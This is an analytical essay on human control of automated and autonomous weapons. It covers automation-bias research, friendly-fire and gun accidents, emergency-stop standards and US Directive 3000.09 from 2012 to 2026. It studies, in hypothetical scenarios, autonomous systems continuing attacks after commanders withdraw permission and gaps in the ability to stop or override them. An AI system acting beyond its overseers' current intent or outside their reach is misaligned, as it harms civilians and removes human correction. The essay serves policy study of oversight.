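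These numbers measure how many weapons a person can direct, not how many mistaken attacks that person would catch. An operator redirecting a missile already knows the task needs doing, whereas an operator with a veto has to notice the one wrong attack among many correct ones. Suppose four drones each find a target within the same ten seconds, and the operator needs five seconds to assess each target, so can assess only two in that time. If the drones need approval, the other two wait. If the operator only has a veto, the other two attack targets that nobody has assessed, even though a human was formally supervising all four.

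The Tomahawk result is more persuasive than a test on students would be because the participants had military backgrounds. But the participants knew that no real missile was flying, and the simulation controlled the number of missiles without reproducing the strain of a real war. The experiment is good evidence that operators' capacity has a limit and that workload predicts it. The exact limit will depend on the weapon, the display and the operator.

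In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings (2006) warns that computer aids for military decisions are especially prone to ethical problems of this kind. A screen that recommends an attack affects what the operator does and how responsible they feel for it.

### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested who is most likely to give in to a computer's advice. They surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including China, Russia and the United States. Participants had to identify aircraft with advice from either a human or an AI system, and the researchers varied how thoroughly they said the system had been tested. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a convenient pattern afterwards.

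People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice even when they should have taken it, a tendency known as algorithm aversion. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most. Participants' answers also depended on the difficulty of the task, their general trust in AI and how competent the adviser was described as being.

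This pattern may explain the behaviour of the Patriot crews, who had enough training to work the system but not enough to know where it failed. The evidence is indirect, because the survey measured familiarity with AI in general, not with one weapon, and Patriot instructors told soldiers to trust the system. The researchers controlled which advice each participant saw, but not how much each already knew about AI. People who know more about AI may also differ in education, age or confidence, which could account for part of the curve.

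Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect them to approach the task differently from the public. This is plausible for recognising a shape, but less so when a soldier thinks the shape is a missile a minute from impact. Their large sample is best at showing how advice and background affect judgement across many kinds of people, but it cannot show how often a trained crew would wrongly fire.

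Expertise does not fully prevent automation bias either. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the cockpit designs of Airbus and Boeing and finds that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It recommends standards for how well users must understand a system before they operate it. For a weapon, such a standard would have to cover the ways the weapon can fail, which Patriot's drills left out.

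### When waiting for a person costs lives

The strongest reason for an automatic mode is that an attack may involve too many missiles for people to handle. Suppose 30 missiles arrive within a minute and an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot. In semi-automatic mode the operator can approve six shots, and the other 24 missiles get through without being fired at. Adding operators helps only if they can divide the missiles between them without confusion. Despite his criticism, Hawley accepts that such saturation attacks clearly require a high level of automation, and warns that operators who trust the system too little can also get people killed. The Defense Science Board also thought that Patriot's largely automatic design would be needed under heavy missile attack. The US directive on autonomy in weapons makes an exception for some defences against such attacks.

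Which mode is better depends on how many real missiles and mislabelled friendly aircraft are in the sky. Let *u* be the share of tracks on which the operator fails to decide in time, *M* the number of real missiles and *F* the number of friendly aircraft the computer has labelled as missiles. Moving from approval to veto (automatic mode) means firing at *u* × *M* more missiles and *u* × *F* more friendly aircraft. With 30 missiles and one mislabelled aircraft, automatic mode stops far more attacks than it causes accidents. In Iraq there were nine missiles in 30 days and tens of thousands of flights, each of which could produce a false track.

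A commander can try to keep the benefit of automatic fire without the risk by allowing it only against ballistic missiles, which no aircraft resembles in flight. This restriction depends on the software classifying targets correctly. The batteries had that setting on 2 April 2003, but it did not protect the F/A-18 because the computer had already labelled its track as a ballistic missile.

Commanders can also switch modes as the threat changes, using automatic fire during a mass attack and requiring approval the rest of the time. Somebody has to recognise the start of the attack, and everyone in the chain of command has to know which mode each battery is in. The officer who called the launchers to ready apparently did not know the battery's mode. Reducing *F* directly may be more reliable. The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4 and giving returning aircraft safe corridors,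 which would protect pilots without requiring crews to decide faster.

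## Stop controls at the weapon: the Lohatlha gun accident and safety standards

An enemy cannot jam a local physical override, such as a power switch on the weapon, but somebody has to reach it in time. On 12 October 2007, an anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers at Lohatlha, a South African army training ground. Its crew was beside it, but the burst probably lasted no more than two seconds.

### Eight guns in a line

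Lekota (2007), in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*, the defence minister's statement to parliament, described eight twin-barrelled 35 mm Oerlikon guns standing 20 metres apart and facing the same way. Their targets were on the ground, 1.5 to 2 kilometres away. The crews had set the guns to manual mode, in which they aim the barrels and then clamp them in position. In the alternative, electric mode, the barrels can move, but a computer keeps them within preset boundaries.

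The gun at the right-hand end of the line stopped firing, and technicians repaired it while the other crews carried on. When its crew started firing again, the gun swung all the way to the left and one barrel fired along the line of guns. Nine soldiers died and 15 were injured. The gun was not operating autonomously, since people had chosen the target and aimed at it.

The first press reports instead suggested a computer fault. *9 killed in army horror* (Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis, 2007) reported that the gun spun through a full circle and fired hundreds of shells while an officer tried to shut it down, but a "computer gremlin" had taken over. ITWeb reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. Within a week, Jim O'Halloran, an air-defence specialist at the publisher Jane's, disputed this. According to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for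 deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he said it was "not a robot gone out of control" and suggested that a jammed shell had set off other ammunition.

The military inquiry agreed with O'Halloran that the fault was mechanical, but found a different one. Semono (2008) reported in *Lekota* that the connection had broken between the lever that selects hand or motor drive and the gearbox that turns the gun. Ten of the army's 48 guns of this type had sheared pins. A pin had failed on a similar gun in another country, and the manufacturer had not told South Africa. Engelbrecht (2008) reported in *Software acquitted* that the inquiry and the police both ruled out software and negligence.

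Two days earlier in the same exercise, another battery had fired 500 to 800 rounds from each of eight guns without an accident. If the ten sheared pins were already broken by then and spread at random among the 48 guns, there was an 87% chance that at least one of those eight guns had a sheared pin. A gun with this fault could therefore probably fire hundreds of rounds normally, so a successful practice shoot was poor evidence that a gun was safe.

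Outsiders cannot check the engineering. Lekota's spokesman said the full report was unlikely to be released, and an opposition party was still asking for it under a later minister, according to Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATHLA REPORT*. The findings Lekota announced do not explain what force turned the gun after the connection broke.

### What anyone could have done in two seconds

The accounts differ on how long the burst lasted. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) covered the same speech by Lekota but gave a much shorter time than the speech's published text.

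| Account | Shots | Time | Shots per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lekota | 15–20 | Under a second | More than 15 |
| Mail & Guardian | 15–20 | An eighth of a second | 120–160 |
| Engelbrecht | 8 | Two seconds | 4 |
| Hosken and colleagues | Hundreds | Until the magazines were empty | About 9 |

Each barrel of this gun fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second. In an eighth of a second, a barrel can fire about one shell. It would need 1.6 to 2.2 seconds to fire 15 to 20, so Lekota must have been wrong about the number of shots, the time or the number of barrels. The firing described in the early press version would have lasted much longer, because a barrel needs 27 seconds to empty a 250-round magazine. In that time an officer could have tried several controls.

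A stop button would have saved few people, if any, in two seconds. Someone not expecting trouble needs about a second to notice it and react, even with a hand near the button. If one of the gun's crew had stopped it after 1.5 seconds, the barrel could already have fired 13 or 14 shells. The shells leave the barrel at about 1,175 metres per second and would have reached the farthest gun, 140 metres away, in roughly an eighth of a second. The soldiers in most danger were at the other guns and could not have reached the button.

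End-stops, which block a gun from turning outside a chosen arc, would have acted sooner. Richard Young, the head of a South African defence technology company, told Engelbrecht that, on the information he had, they were apparently not in place. He said they would also have cut the gun's electrical and hydraulic power. Young was not part of the inquiry, and he was sure that there had been negligence, which contradicts its findings. But his engineering point is sound, because an end-stop works even if nobody notices that something is wrong.

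Designers could also fit a switch that cuts the firing circuit whenever the barrel points outside the arc. The switch would have to measure the barrel's angle directly. If it measured the angle at the motor or gearbox, a broken connection like the one at Lohatlha could leave it showing a safe angle while the barrel pointed at the next crew.

### A gun built to fire without waiting

Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, is a warship's last defence against incoming missiles. Its land version, the C-RAM gun, protects bases from rockets. The US Navy's *Fire Controlman, Volume 2* (2000), a training course for sailors, describes two main modes. In automatic mode, the computer determines whether an object is a threat, fires at it and assesses whether it has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer recommends firing and an operator fires the gun. Operators can control the gun from a panel near it or from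 another in the ship's combat information centre, and they can break off an engagement with a hold-fire control.

NAVSEA, the US Navy's command for ship systems, says guns of this kind are made to respond faster than humans can react. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last 1,850 metres, roughly the distance at which Phalanx opens fire, in about six seconds. The current version could fire about 460 rounds in that time. If an operator in manual mode took two seconds to respond to the recommendation, the gun would fire 150 fewer rounds, a reduction of about a third.

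On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the American battleship *Missouri* fired chaff, a cloud of material that decoys radar-guided missiles, as an Iraqi anti-ship missile approached. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate *Jarrett*, two to three miles away, fired a short burst at the chaff. An estimated four rounds hit the *Missouri*, according to the recollection of its former executive officer. One passed through a guest cabin, but nobody was hurt. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* attributes the incident to a malfunction that it does not explain.

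Phalanx is supposed to ignore objects that are too slow or are moving away from the ship, and drifting chaff should at least be too slow. That supports a malfunction as the explanation, although operators can also adjust the speed limits. The hold-fire control was of little use in either case. The rounds needed at least three seconds to reach the *Missouri*, so the burst may have been over before anyone could see where it was going. The crew could have held fire in advance because another ship was nearby, but a missile was approaching. Fixed end-stops, which can keep a gun from hitting its own ship, cannot protect another ship whose position keeps changing.

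In other accidents, people had more opportunity to intervene. In October 1989 a Phalanx on the *El Paso* shot down a target drone in an exercise, then fired at it again as it fell. Rounds hit the bridge of the *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. An operator might have prevented this by holding fire as soon as the drone was hit, if there was time. In June 1996 a Japanese ship's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft that was towing a target. Both crew members ejected safely. Requiring a human order to fire did not prevent this accident. Investigators found that the gunnery officer had given the order too early.

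Keeping a gun from firing automatically also carries a risk. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate *Stark* with two missiles while the ship's Phalanx gun was on standby, and 37 sailors died. Nobody can know whether the gun would have stopped either missile.

### Emergency stops on machines

The most detailed rules for stop controls are written for factory machinery. ISO 13850, the international standard for emergency stops on machinery, requires the stop to be available at all times and to override every other function in every operating mode. Operators must be able to reach it from their control stations, and designers add more buttons wherever their risk assessment shows a need. Once someone presses the button, the machine must stay stopped until a person resets the button by hand, and the reset alone must not restart the machine. The standard treats the emergency stop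 as a supplement to guards and other protection, never a substitute for them, and the Lohatlha accident is consistent with that approach.

A related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, divides stops into three categories:

- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts immediately, and they coast to a halt.
- **Category 1** uses power to bring the parts to a controlled halt, then cuts it.
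- **Category 2** brings the parts to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1, both of which end with no power to the machine's moving parts. Suppose a gun is rotating at 100 degrees per second when somebody presses the button. In a category 1 stop, the motor brakes the gun before losing power. If it can slow the gun by 200 degrees per second every second, the gun halts in half a second, after turning 25 degrees. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately. If friction then slows the gun by only 50 degrees per second every second, it coasts for two seconds and turns 100 degrees, perhaps sweeping across its own crew. The controlled stop is safer for the rotation, provided that the motor still works, but the firing circuit should lose power at once.

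Cutting the power does not stop every gun. External power turns the barrels of a Phalanx, and the gun stops firing when they stop turning. The gas-operated Oerlikon uses gas from each shot to load the next, so it can keep firing without electricity unless its trigger mechanism is designed to spring back to a safe position when the power fails.

The rules on software in emergency stops have loosened. The 1997 edition of IEC 60204-1 required a category 0 emergency stop to use hard-wired electromechanical parts and not to depend on software or a communications network. Later editions allow programmable electronics that meet standards for safety-related control systems. A modern emergency stop can therefore comply with the rules for machinery without being a local physical override in the sense used here. European machinery law excludes weapons, so it does not settle what a weapon needs either.

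### Military safety rules

MIL-STD-882E, the US military's general standard for system safety, requires designers to identify hazards and deal with them in a set order of preference. They should remove a hazard if they can, and otherwise change the design to reduce the risk. If that is not enough, they add safety devices, then warnings, and rely last on procedures and training. For the gun at Lohatlha, a pin that did not shear would rank above an end-stop, and an end-stop above an instruction to watch the barrel. The standard does not prescribe a stop button, or specify who must be able to reach one or what state a stop should leave the weapon in.

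The standard allows software to control a weapon, but requires more analysis and testing the more control the software has over something dangerous. Its highest category of control, "autonomous", applies only to software that can cause an accident with no chance for anyone or anything to detect the danger and intervene. If independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, the software falls into the next category. A stop control that takes 1.5 seconds to use would not justify the lower category for a gun that can kill a neighbouring crew in one second, even if the control works perfectly.

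Fuzes have stricter physical rules. MIL-STD-1316, the US standard for fuze safety, requires at least two independent safety features, each able to prevent the fuze from arming by accident. Different physical conditions must release them, and at least one of those conditions must arise from the launch or come after it. In an artillery shell, the shock of firing might release one lock and the shell's spin the other. Dropping the shell may produce a similar shock but not the spin, so the second lock should still prevent arming. The chance that the safety system fails before the arming sequence begins must be no more than one in a million.

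The safety features keep the fuze unarmed until the munition is a safe distance from the people who launched it. They work even when no message arrives and nobody is within reach. Designers may rely partly on electronics, but a wrong command from the weapon's main computer should not be enough to arm a munition that has never left its launcher. Once the munition is armed, these features no longer protect anyone. For the drone sent after radar trucks, they would protect the launch crew at 13:45 but not the refugees at 14:15.

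In 2007 the Pentagon also published a safety guide for unmanned systems. It calls for an authorised person or control system to be able to abort an operation and return the system to a safe state, "if possible". It does not require the abort to bypass software or the control to be on the vehicle. Other rules in the guide come closer to a physical override. Designers should keep weapons isolated from power for as long as practical, and crews should treat the system as unsafe until they have verified that it is safe. If the command link fails, the system should change to a state that its designers chose in advance, so a drone that continued its attack could comply if its designers had intended this.

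### Where to put the switch

Factory designers put the emergency stop where anyone in danger can reach it quickly. An enemy could use the same button on a weapon, for example to stop a gun guarding a base.

Making a weapon easy to stop and hard to restart would partly solve this problem. The rule that a reset must not restart the machine already separates the two, and a weapon could also require a key or a code before it fired again, much as a nuclear weapon with a coded lock does. The intruder could then stop the gun but not use it against its owners. This is probably enough for a drone waiting on the ground, but it is less satisfactory for a defensive gun, because an attacker wants the gun to stop firing.

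Designers can instead put the switch behind the gun, inside the guarded perimeter, and connect it by cable, which also keeps the person using it out of the line of fire. The designers must then decide what happens if the cable breaks. In a factory, a broken wire normally stops the machine, because the machine runs only while current flows through the stop circuit. If a gun worked that way, a shell splinter that cut the cable would leave the base undefended. If the gun kept working with a broken cable, the switch might do nothing when the crew pressed it. Designers face the same choice with a jammed radio link, although a crew can protect 50 metres of cable by burying or armouring it.

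There is a similar disagreement over what "off" should mean. Cutting the power makes most factory machines harmless, but a weapon contains explosives that need little or no outside energy to go off. A gun may stop with a shell in a hot barrel, and the heat can set off the shell. A drone that loses power in the air falls with its warhead, whose fuze may already be armed and may have its own store of electricity. MIL-STD-1316 therefore requires electrically fired fuzes to have a way of draining their firing energy after their working life, but that does not make the warhead safe as soon as the power is cut.

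Crews can also be wrong about whether a weapon is empty. In May 1994 sailors on the *Lake Erie*, in port at Pearl Harbor, were testing the firing circuit of a Phalanx when it fired two rounds over Hawaii. An investigation found that nobody had properly carried out the required inspections, and the rounds had gone unnoticed in the ammunition drive. They apparently landed on undeveloped hills, and no injuries were reported. A stop control should therefore show the crew the weapon's state, including whether it is loaded and whether the fuze is armed, because otherwise they may approach it too soon.

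### Why the last switch is on the launcher

Because a gun stays with its crew, a switch on it can prevent the next burst, though it cannot stop rounds already in the air. A missile or an attack drone carries its warhead, sensors and software away with it, so a switch on the launcher can no longer stop it. Any later order to stop must travel by radio or cable, as destruct commands do on test ranges, or the weapon must stop itself.

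Until launch, the crew can intervene without relying on the drone's software. They can leave a safety pin in the fuze, disconnect the battery, or turn a key that breaks the launcher's firing circuit. The fuze is also still unarmed because it has not detected a launch. These protections all end within seconds of one another, as the crew pull the pin, the launcher fires, and the fuze arms once the drone is far enough away. Designers could build a fuze that returns to a safe state on command, but the drone would need a working link to receive the command.

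The launcher switch is more useful when a unit sends many drones. Suppose a truck carries 20 and launches one every ten seconds from 14:00. If the crew learn of a mistake and turn the key 55 seconds later, six drones are already in the air, but the other 14 stay on the truck. If all 20 had launched at once, turning the key would have stopped none of them. A slower launch gives the crew more time to prevent part of a mistaken attack, but the enemy's air defences then face fewer drones at a time, and the commander may have chosen a swarm to overwhelm them.

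## The US directive on autonomy in weapons, 2012 to 2026

Directive 3000.09 contains the American rules on what an autonomous weapon must do after launch and who may bring it into service. The original text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), was the first policy this detailed that any country had made public, according to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons. The department replaced it in January 2023 with a revised text of the same title, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

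Under the directive, senior officials approve a type of weapon for a type of use. Perhaps years before the radar mission, they would have approved this model of drone, with this software, for attacks on radar vehicles. The commander would still have to issue the order at 13:30.

The directive binds only the Department of Defense. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not cover the CIA, which has also used armed drones. The directive also excludes mines, although they fit its definition of an autonomous weapon, and munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided missiles. A fibre-optic drone that a pilot steers until impact would probably count as hand-guided.

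### Who selected the target

The directive sorts weapons by the operator's role in selecting targets. An autonomous weapon can select its own targets. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon designed so that an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable, even if the weapon malfunctions. This requirement is hard to meet with a gun as fast as Phalanx.

A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track targets, time the shot and guide the weapon on its final approach, so a drone with terminal guidance would usually count as semi-autonomous.

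The 2023 text defines the term "specific target group" for the first time. The term covers a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not a model of tank. Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considers this the most significant clarification in the new version in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. By this definition the radar mission is autonomous, because "radar vehicles" are a type. If the commander had chosen four trucks that a scout had found beside a bridge, the same drone could count as semi-autonomous, provided it was intended to attack only those four.

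The definitions overlap because an autonomous weapon *can* select targets itself, while a semi-autonomous weapon is *intended* to attack only targets an operator has selected. A drone with a hunting mode that nobody plans to use fits both definitions. The 2023 text narrows the overlap by treating a weapon as semi-autonomous for review purposes only if it has no mode intended for autonomous use. This test still depends on the department's intentions, which outsiders cannot discover by examining the drone.

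### Two reviews, four exemptions and a waiver

An autonomous weapon needs the approval of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

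At the first review, the officials check that the design lets people exercise judgement over the use of force, keeps attacks within limits of time and area, accounts for risks to anything that is not a target, and resists tampering. At the second, they check that tests have covered realistic conditions, including enemy countermeasures, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages.

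An approval has no end date, but it stops covering a weapon if the software, missions, targets, surroundings or expected countermeasures change beyond what the officials approved. The approval therefore expires on a condition, but people have to notice that the condition has been met. For a drone with frequent software updates, whether the approval still applies depends heavily on who decides which changes are substantial.

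Four kinds of weapon need no senior review:

1. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode.
2. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or vehicles with people in them against sudden or mass attack, and that target only objects.
3. Operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles or vessels, and that target only objects.
4. Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some kinds of jamming, against objects.

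The second exemption covers Phalanx. In 2012 the exemption applied only to the defence of crewed bases and vehicles, which Scharre reads as requiring people beside the weapon who could shut it down by hand. The 2023 text drops this requirement and adds the third exemption. The supervisor of a gun on an uncrewed ship cannot shut the gun down by hand and must rely on a communications link. If jamming cuts that link, nobody is supervising the gun, but it still meets the definition of an operator-supervised weapon because the definition concerns how the weapon was designed.

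The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre notes that three officials had to request a waiver together under the 2012 text, whereas any one of four can now request it alone. The 2012 text also ruled out waiving the legal review. The 2023 waiver clause has no such exception, but a separate paragraph, which a waiver does not affect, still requires the armed services to conduct legal reviews. A waiver also leaves the limits on time and area in force, but it removes the check by senior officials that the weapon keeps to them.

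According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), Congress has since passed laws that require the department to notify it of any waiver, report each year until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to the directive.

### No approval needed for each attack

Both versions of the directive require weapons that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither requires a person to approve each attack. According to the Congressional Research Service, judgement here means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and the US government has described "appropriate" as a flexible term that varies with the weapon and the situation.

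Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, gives the example of a future air-to-air missile fired where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and a pilot launches the missile, which then searches for a target using its own recognition software. Nobody can override the missile after launch. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, holds that the commander and the pilot have exercised the human judgement the directive requires.

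Even officials often misstate what the directive requires. In 2021 an Army colonel working on defences against drones said that department policy required a person to authorise the engagement. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected him. In June 2026 a department official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). That is true only in the loose sense that a person gives the first order. A commander who believed the official might expect to approve each strike, then find that the weapon was not designed to allow it.

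### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms that lose their link | Must not select new targets | No separate rule |
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area and other relevant constraints |
| If the weapon cannot keep to the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
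| What testing must achieve | "Ensure" that weapons meet the requirements | Give "sufficient confidence" that they do |
| Supervised defensive weapons exempt from review | Those defending crewed bases and vehicles | Also those working through a network, or defending uncrewed vehicles |
| Who can request a waiver | Three officials together | Any one of four officials |

The revision's area limit and its use of the word "obtain" are stricter than what they replaced, but its exemptions, waiver and standard for testing are looser. Scharre concludes from the new limits that the department cannot field an autonomous weapon that is unbounded in time and geography.

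### What a weapon without a link has to do

Under the 2023 text, a weapon that cannot complete an engagement within its limits must either end the engagement or obtain input from an operator before continuing. If it cannot reach an operator, it must end the engagement. The 2012 wording was weaker because it required the weapon only to "seek" input, so a designer could have argued that a drone that asked for input and received no reply had complied.

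Losing the link is not a reason to stop under either text. If the commander withdraws permission at 14:15 but jamming blocks the message, the radar drone can still attack a truck at 14:18, because the drone is inside the rectangle and its time limit is 14:40.

The rule requires the limits to be consistent with the intentions of the commander and operator, and by 14:18 the commander no longer intends the attack. But officials review a design long before the mission, and in practice the drone can follow only the intentions that people turned into limits before launch.

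A commander could make recent contact with headquarters one of those limits, because the 2023 text allows for "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". The directive therefore allows permission to expire without recent contact, but does not require this.

| Drone with no link | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, attacking the truck its pilot selected | May finish the attack | May finish the attack |
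| Semi-autonomous, has lost sight of that truck | Must not select another | No separate rule |
| Autonomous, inside its limits | May attack | May attack |
| Autonomous, past its time limit | Must stop or seek input | Must stop |
| Autonomous, outside its area | No separate rule | Must stop |

The rule also depends on the drone being able to detect when it has broken a limit. If the enemy also jams satellite navigation, the drone may be unable to determine whether it is still inside the rectangle. On a cautious reading, a drone that cannot establish its position cannot comply and must stop, but the directive does not address this case. It also does not specify what the drone should do after it ends an engagement.

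### Why the lost-link sentence disappeared

The department appears never to have explained publicly why it dropped the 2012 rule on lost links. According to Breaking Defense, Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revision was "not a major policy change". Scharre annotated the new text line by line, but covered only the most significant changes and did not mention the dropped rule.

That would make sense if the sentence was redundant, and there is a good argument that it was. A semi-autonomous weapon is by definition intended to engage only targets an operator has selected. If engineers build a drone to pick new targets when its link fails, they have given it an autonomous mode, and it needs a senior review unless another exemption applies. The 2012 text had the same effect, because it allowed a weapon to break the lost-link rule only if senior officials approved it.

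The argument works less well for accidents than for deliberate design choices. Suppose a fault makes a drone lock on to the nearest vehicle whenever its link drops. Under the old sentence, its designers had failed to meet a specific requirement, and a test team could have discovered this by cutting the link during a trial. Under the new text, the drone is still *intended* to be semi-autonomous, and loss of communications, one of the most predictable failures in war, falls under the general duty to minimise failures. The 2023 glossary lists jamming and poor communications among the causes of failure, but it defines minimising as reducing the risk of unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the aims of the mission.

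The department may also have wanted more freedom to build weapons that work under jamming. Horowitz wrote in 2025 that the war in Ukraine had shown the need for AI-enabled weapons, because electronic warfare disrupts remotely piloted ones, and that this was one reason for a new version of the directive. But Horowitz did not connect this to the deleted sentence, so this explanation is a guess.

### Turning functions on and off

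The directive requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate a weapon's functions. The controls must also give feedback on the weapon's status. The 2023 text adds that, to be clear, they should for example show which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Such a display might have helped the Patriot officer in 2003 who apparently did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode.

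These are requirements for procedures and displays. They do not specify a physical switch or guarantee that an operator can switch a function off in flight.

Weapons must also have anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause. The directive leaves the method to engineers and other standards. It does not require a weapon to check a signed order, so a drone that obeyed whoever sat at its control station could comply if the station was secure enough.

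The 2023 text also incorporates five ethical principles for AI that the department adopted in 2020. One of them, "governable", calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that show unintended behaviour. A strict reading would rule out Horowitz's missile, which nobody can recall, but Horowitz evidently reads the principle less strictly. It does not specify who or what must deactivate the system, so a weapon that detected its own fault and shut itself down might satisfy it. But self-monitoring would not help the refugees beside the radar trucks, because a drone that attacked one of those trucks would be behaving as its designers intended.

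### Judgement or control

Human Rights Watch objects that the directive doesn't ban any weapons, even those that target people. It also objects that the directive doesn't define an "appropriate" level of judgement or say who decides what is appropriate. It welcomes the new limit on area but criticises the change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" and the removal of several references to "control". An official explained at a briefing that the word "control" had raised questions about how it differed from judgement. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers both the decision and the physical act of preventing harm.

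The new definition of an "unintended engagement", read in full, still includes unacceptable collateral damage, which makes one of Human Rights Watch's complaints weaker. The group feared that the definition would cover attacks on the wrong target but not excessive harm to civilians from an attack on the right one.

Defenders of the directive reply that critics have misunderstood it from the start. Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, writes that the 2012 version restricted neither development nor use, although Human Rights Watch called it a moratorium. Kahn explains that its apparent time limit was the ten-year life of every department directive, and that the directive identifies weapons that need extra scrutiny without banning or permitting particular ones. Horowitz describes the senior review as a simple checklist of rules that already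 apply to all weapons, and argues that meeting it is no great burden and gives troops more confidence in their weapons.

Horowitz is right about what the text permits, but if the review mostly repeats existing rules, as this defence suggests, it adds little protection. Horowitz also claims that Phalanx "has been used safely for decades", which is hard to reconcile with the officer killed on the *Iwo Jima* and the rounds that hit the *Missouri*.

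Nobody outside the government can judge how well the review works. In 2019 a department spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The exemptions may have covered everything the department wanted to field. Four years later, DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not discuss the review of any particular weapon. Human Rights Watch's strongest point is its request for openness about reviews and waivers, because the case for openness does not depend on which side is right about control.

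### An update due in September

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update to the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and a review every year after that. By early December the department had published no update, so the 2023 text remained the latest public version. The memorandum also called for a classified annex, and the department may have given Congress information that it has not made public.

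NSPM-11 orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also to make sure that the AI they adopt is "controllable". It defines this as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed, which nobody can do for a drone under heavy jamming. If the new directive applied that definition to every moment of a mission, it would be much stricter about lost links than either earlier version. The definition would add very little if officials only had to be able to correct a weapon between missions.

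In a letter, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the department how the new version would prevent friendly fire. He warned that the United States could lose access to foreign bases because of an incident, which gives an adversary a reason to provoke one by manipulating weapons the department has fielded hastily.

Others want the directive to cover more. CSIS argues that it should treat software that chooses targets and assigns drones to them as a weapon itself. The 2023 text already addresses part of this problem by defining an operator as a person. If software alone selects a truck and sends a drone after it, no operator has selected the target, so the drone cannot count as semi-autonomous on that basis. But the directive does not apply to systems that are not weapons, so the software might not be reviewed even if the drone was. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning,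 according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### A new command and an unwilling supplier

The Pentagon also plans an Autonomous Warfare Command, which could change who holds authority over these weapons before an attack. Under the 2023 text, the armed services develop weapons, submit them for review and certify that operators are trained. Combatant commanders, who run operations, must use each weapon only in ways that its approval or exemption covers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the new command would have "service-like authorities", so it might both develop and use weapons. Special Operations Command already has a similar double role in the directive. The plan needs legislation, but according to the memo Vincent obtained, the defense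 secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The Pentagon aims for an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Nothing announced so far would transfer the senior review to the new command or change who approves an attack.

The directive gives suppliers no authority over how the armed forces use a weapon, but in 2026 one supplier tried to set limits by contract. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, rejected changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. According to Fudan University, the Pentagon wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use" and designated the company a "supply chain risk", and a federal court then issued an injunction against the designation. A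 supplier can therefore refuse to sell on the government's terms, at the risk of losing the business, but it is much less likely to be able to withdraw permission once troops depend on its software. NSPM-11 orders agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable such a system or prevent its use, and to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy. Adversaries are included because they might otherwise find and use a switch that a supplier had kept for itself.

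## Meaningful human control and the Geneva text of 2026

The American directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Campaigners for a treaty prefer "meaningful human control", and diplomats in Geneva have argued over such phrases since 2014. In September 2026 they agreed on a text that requires "control and human judgement", but in November they could not agree to make it binding law.

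### Where the phrase came from

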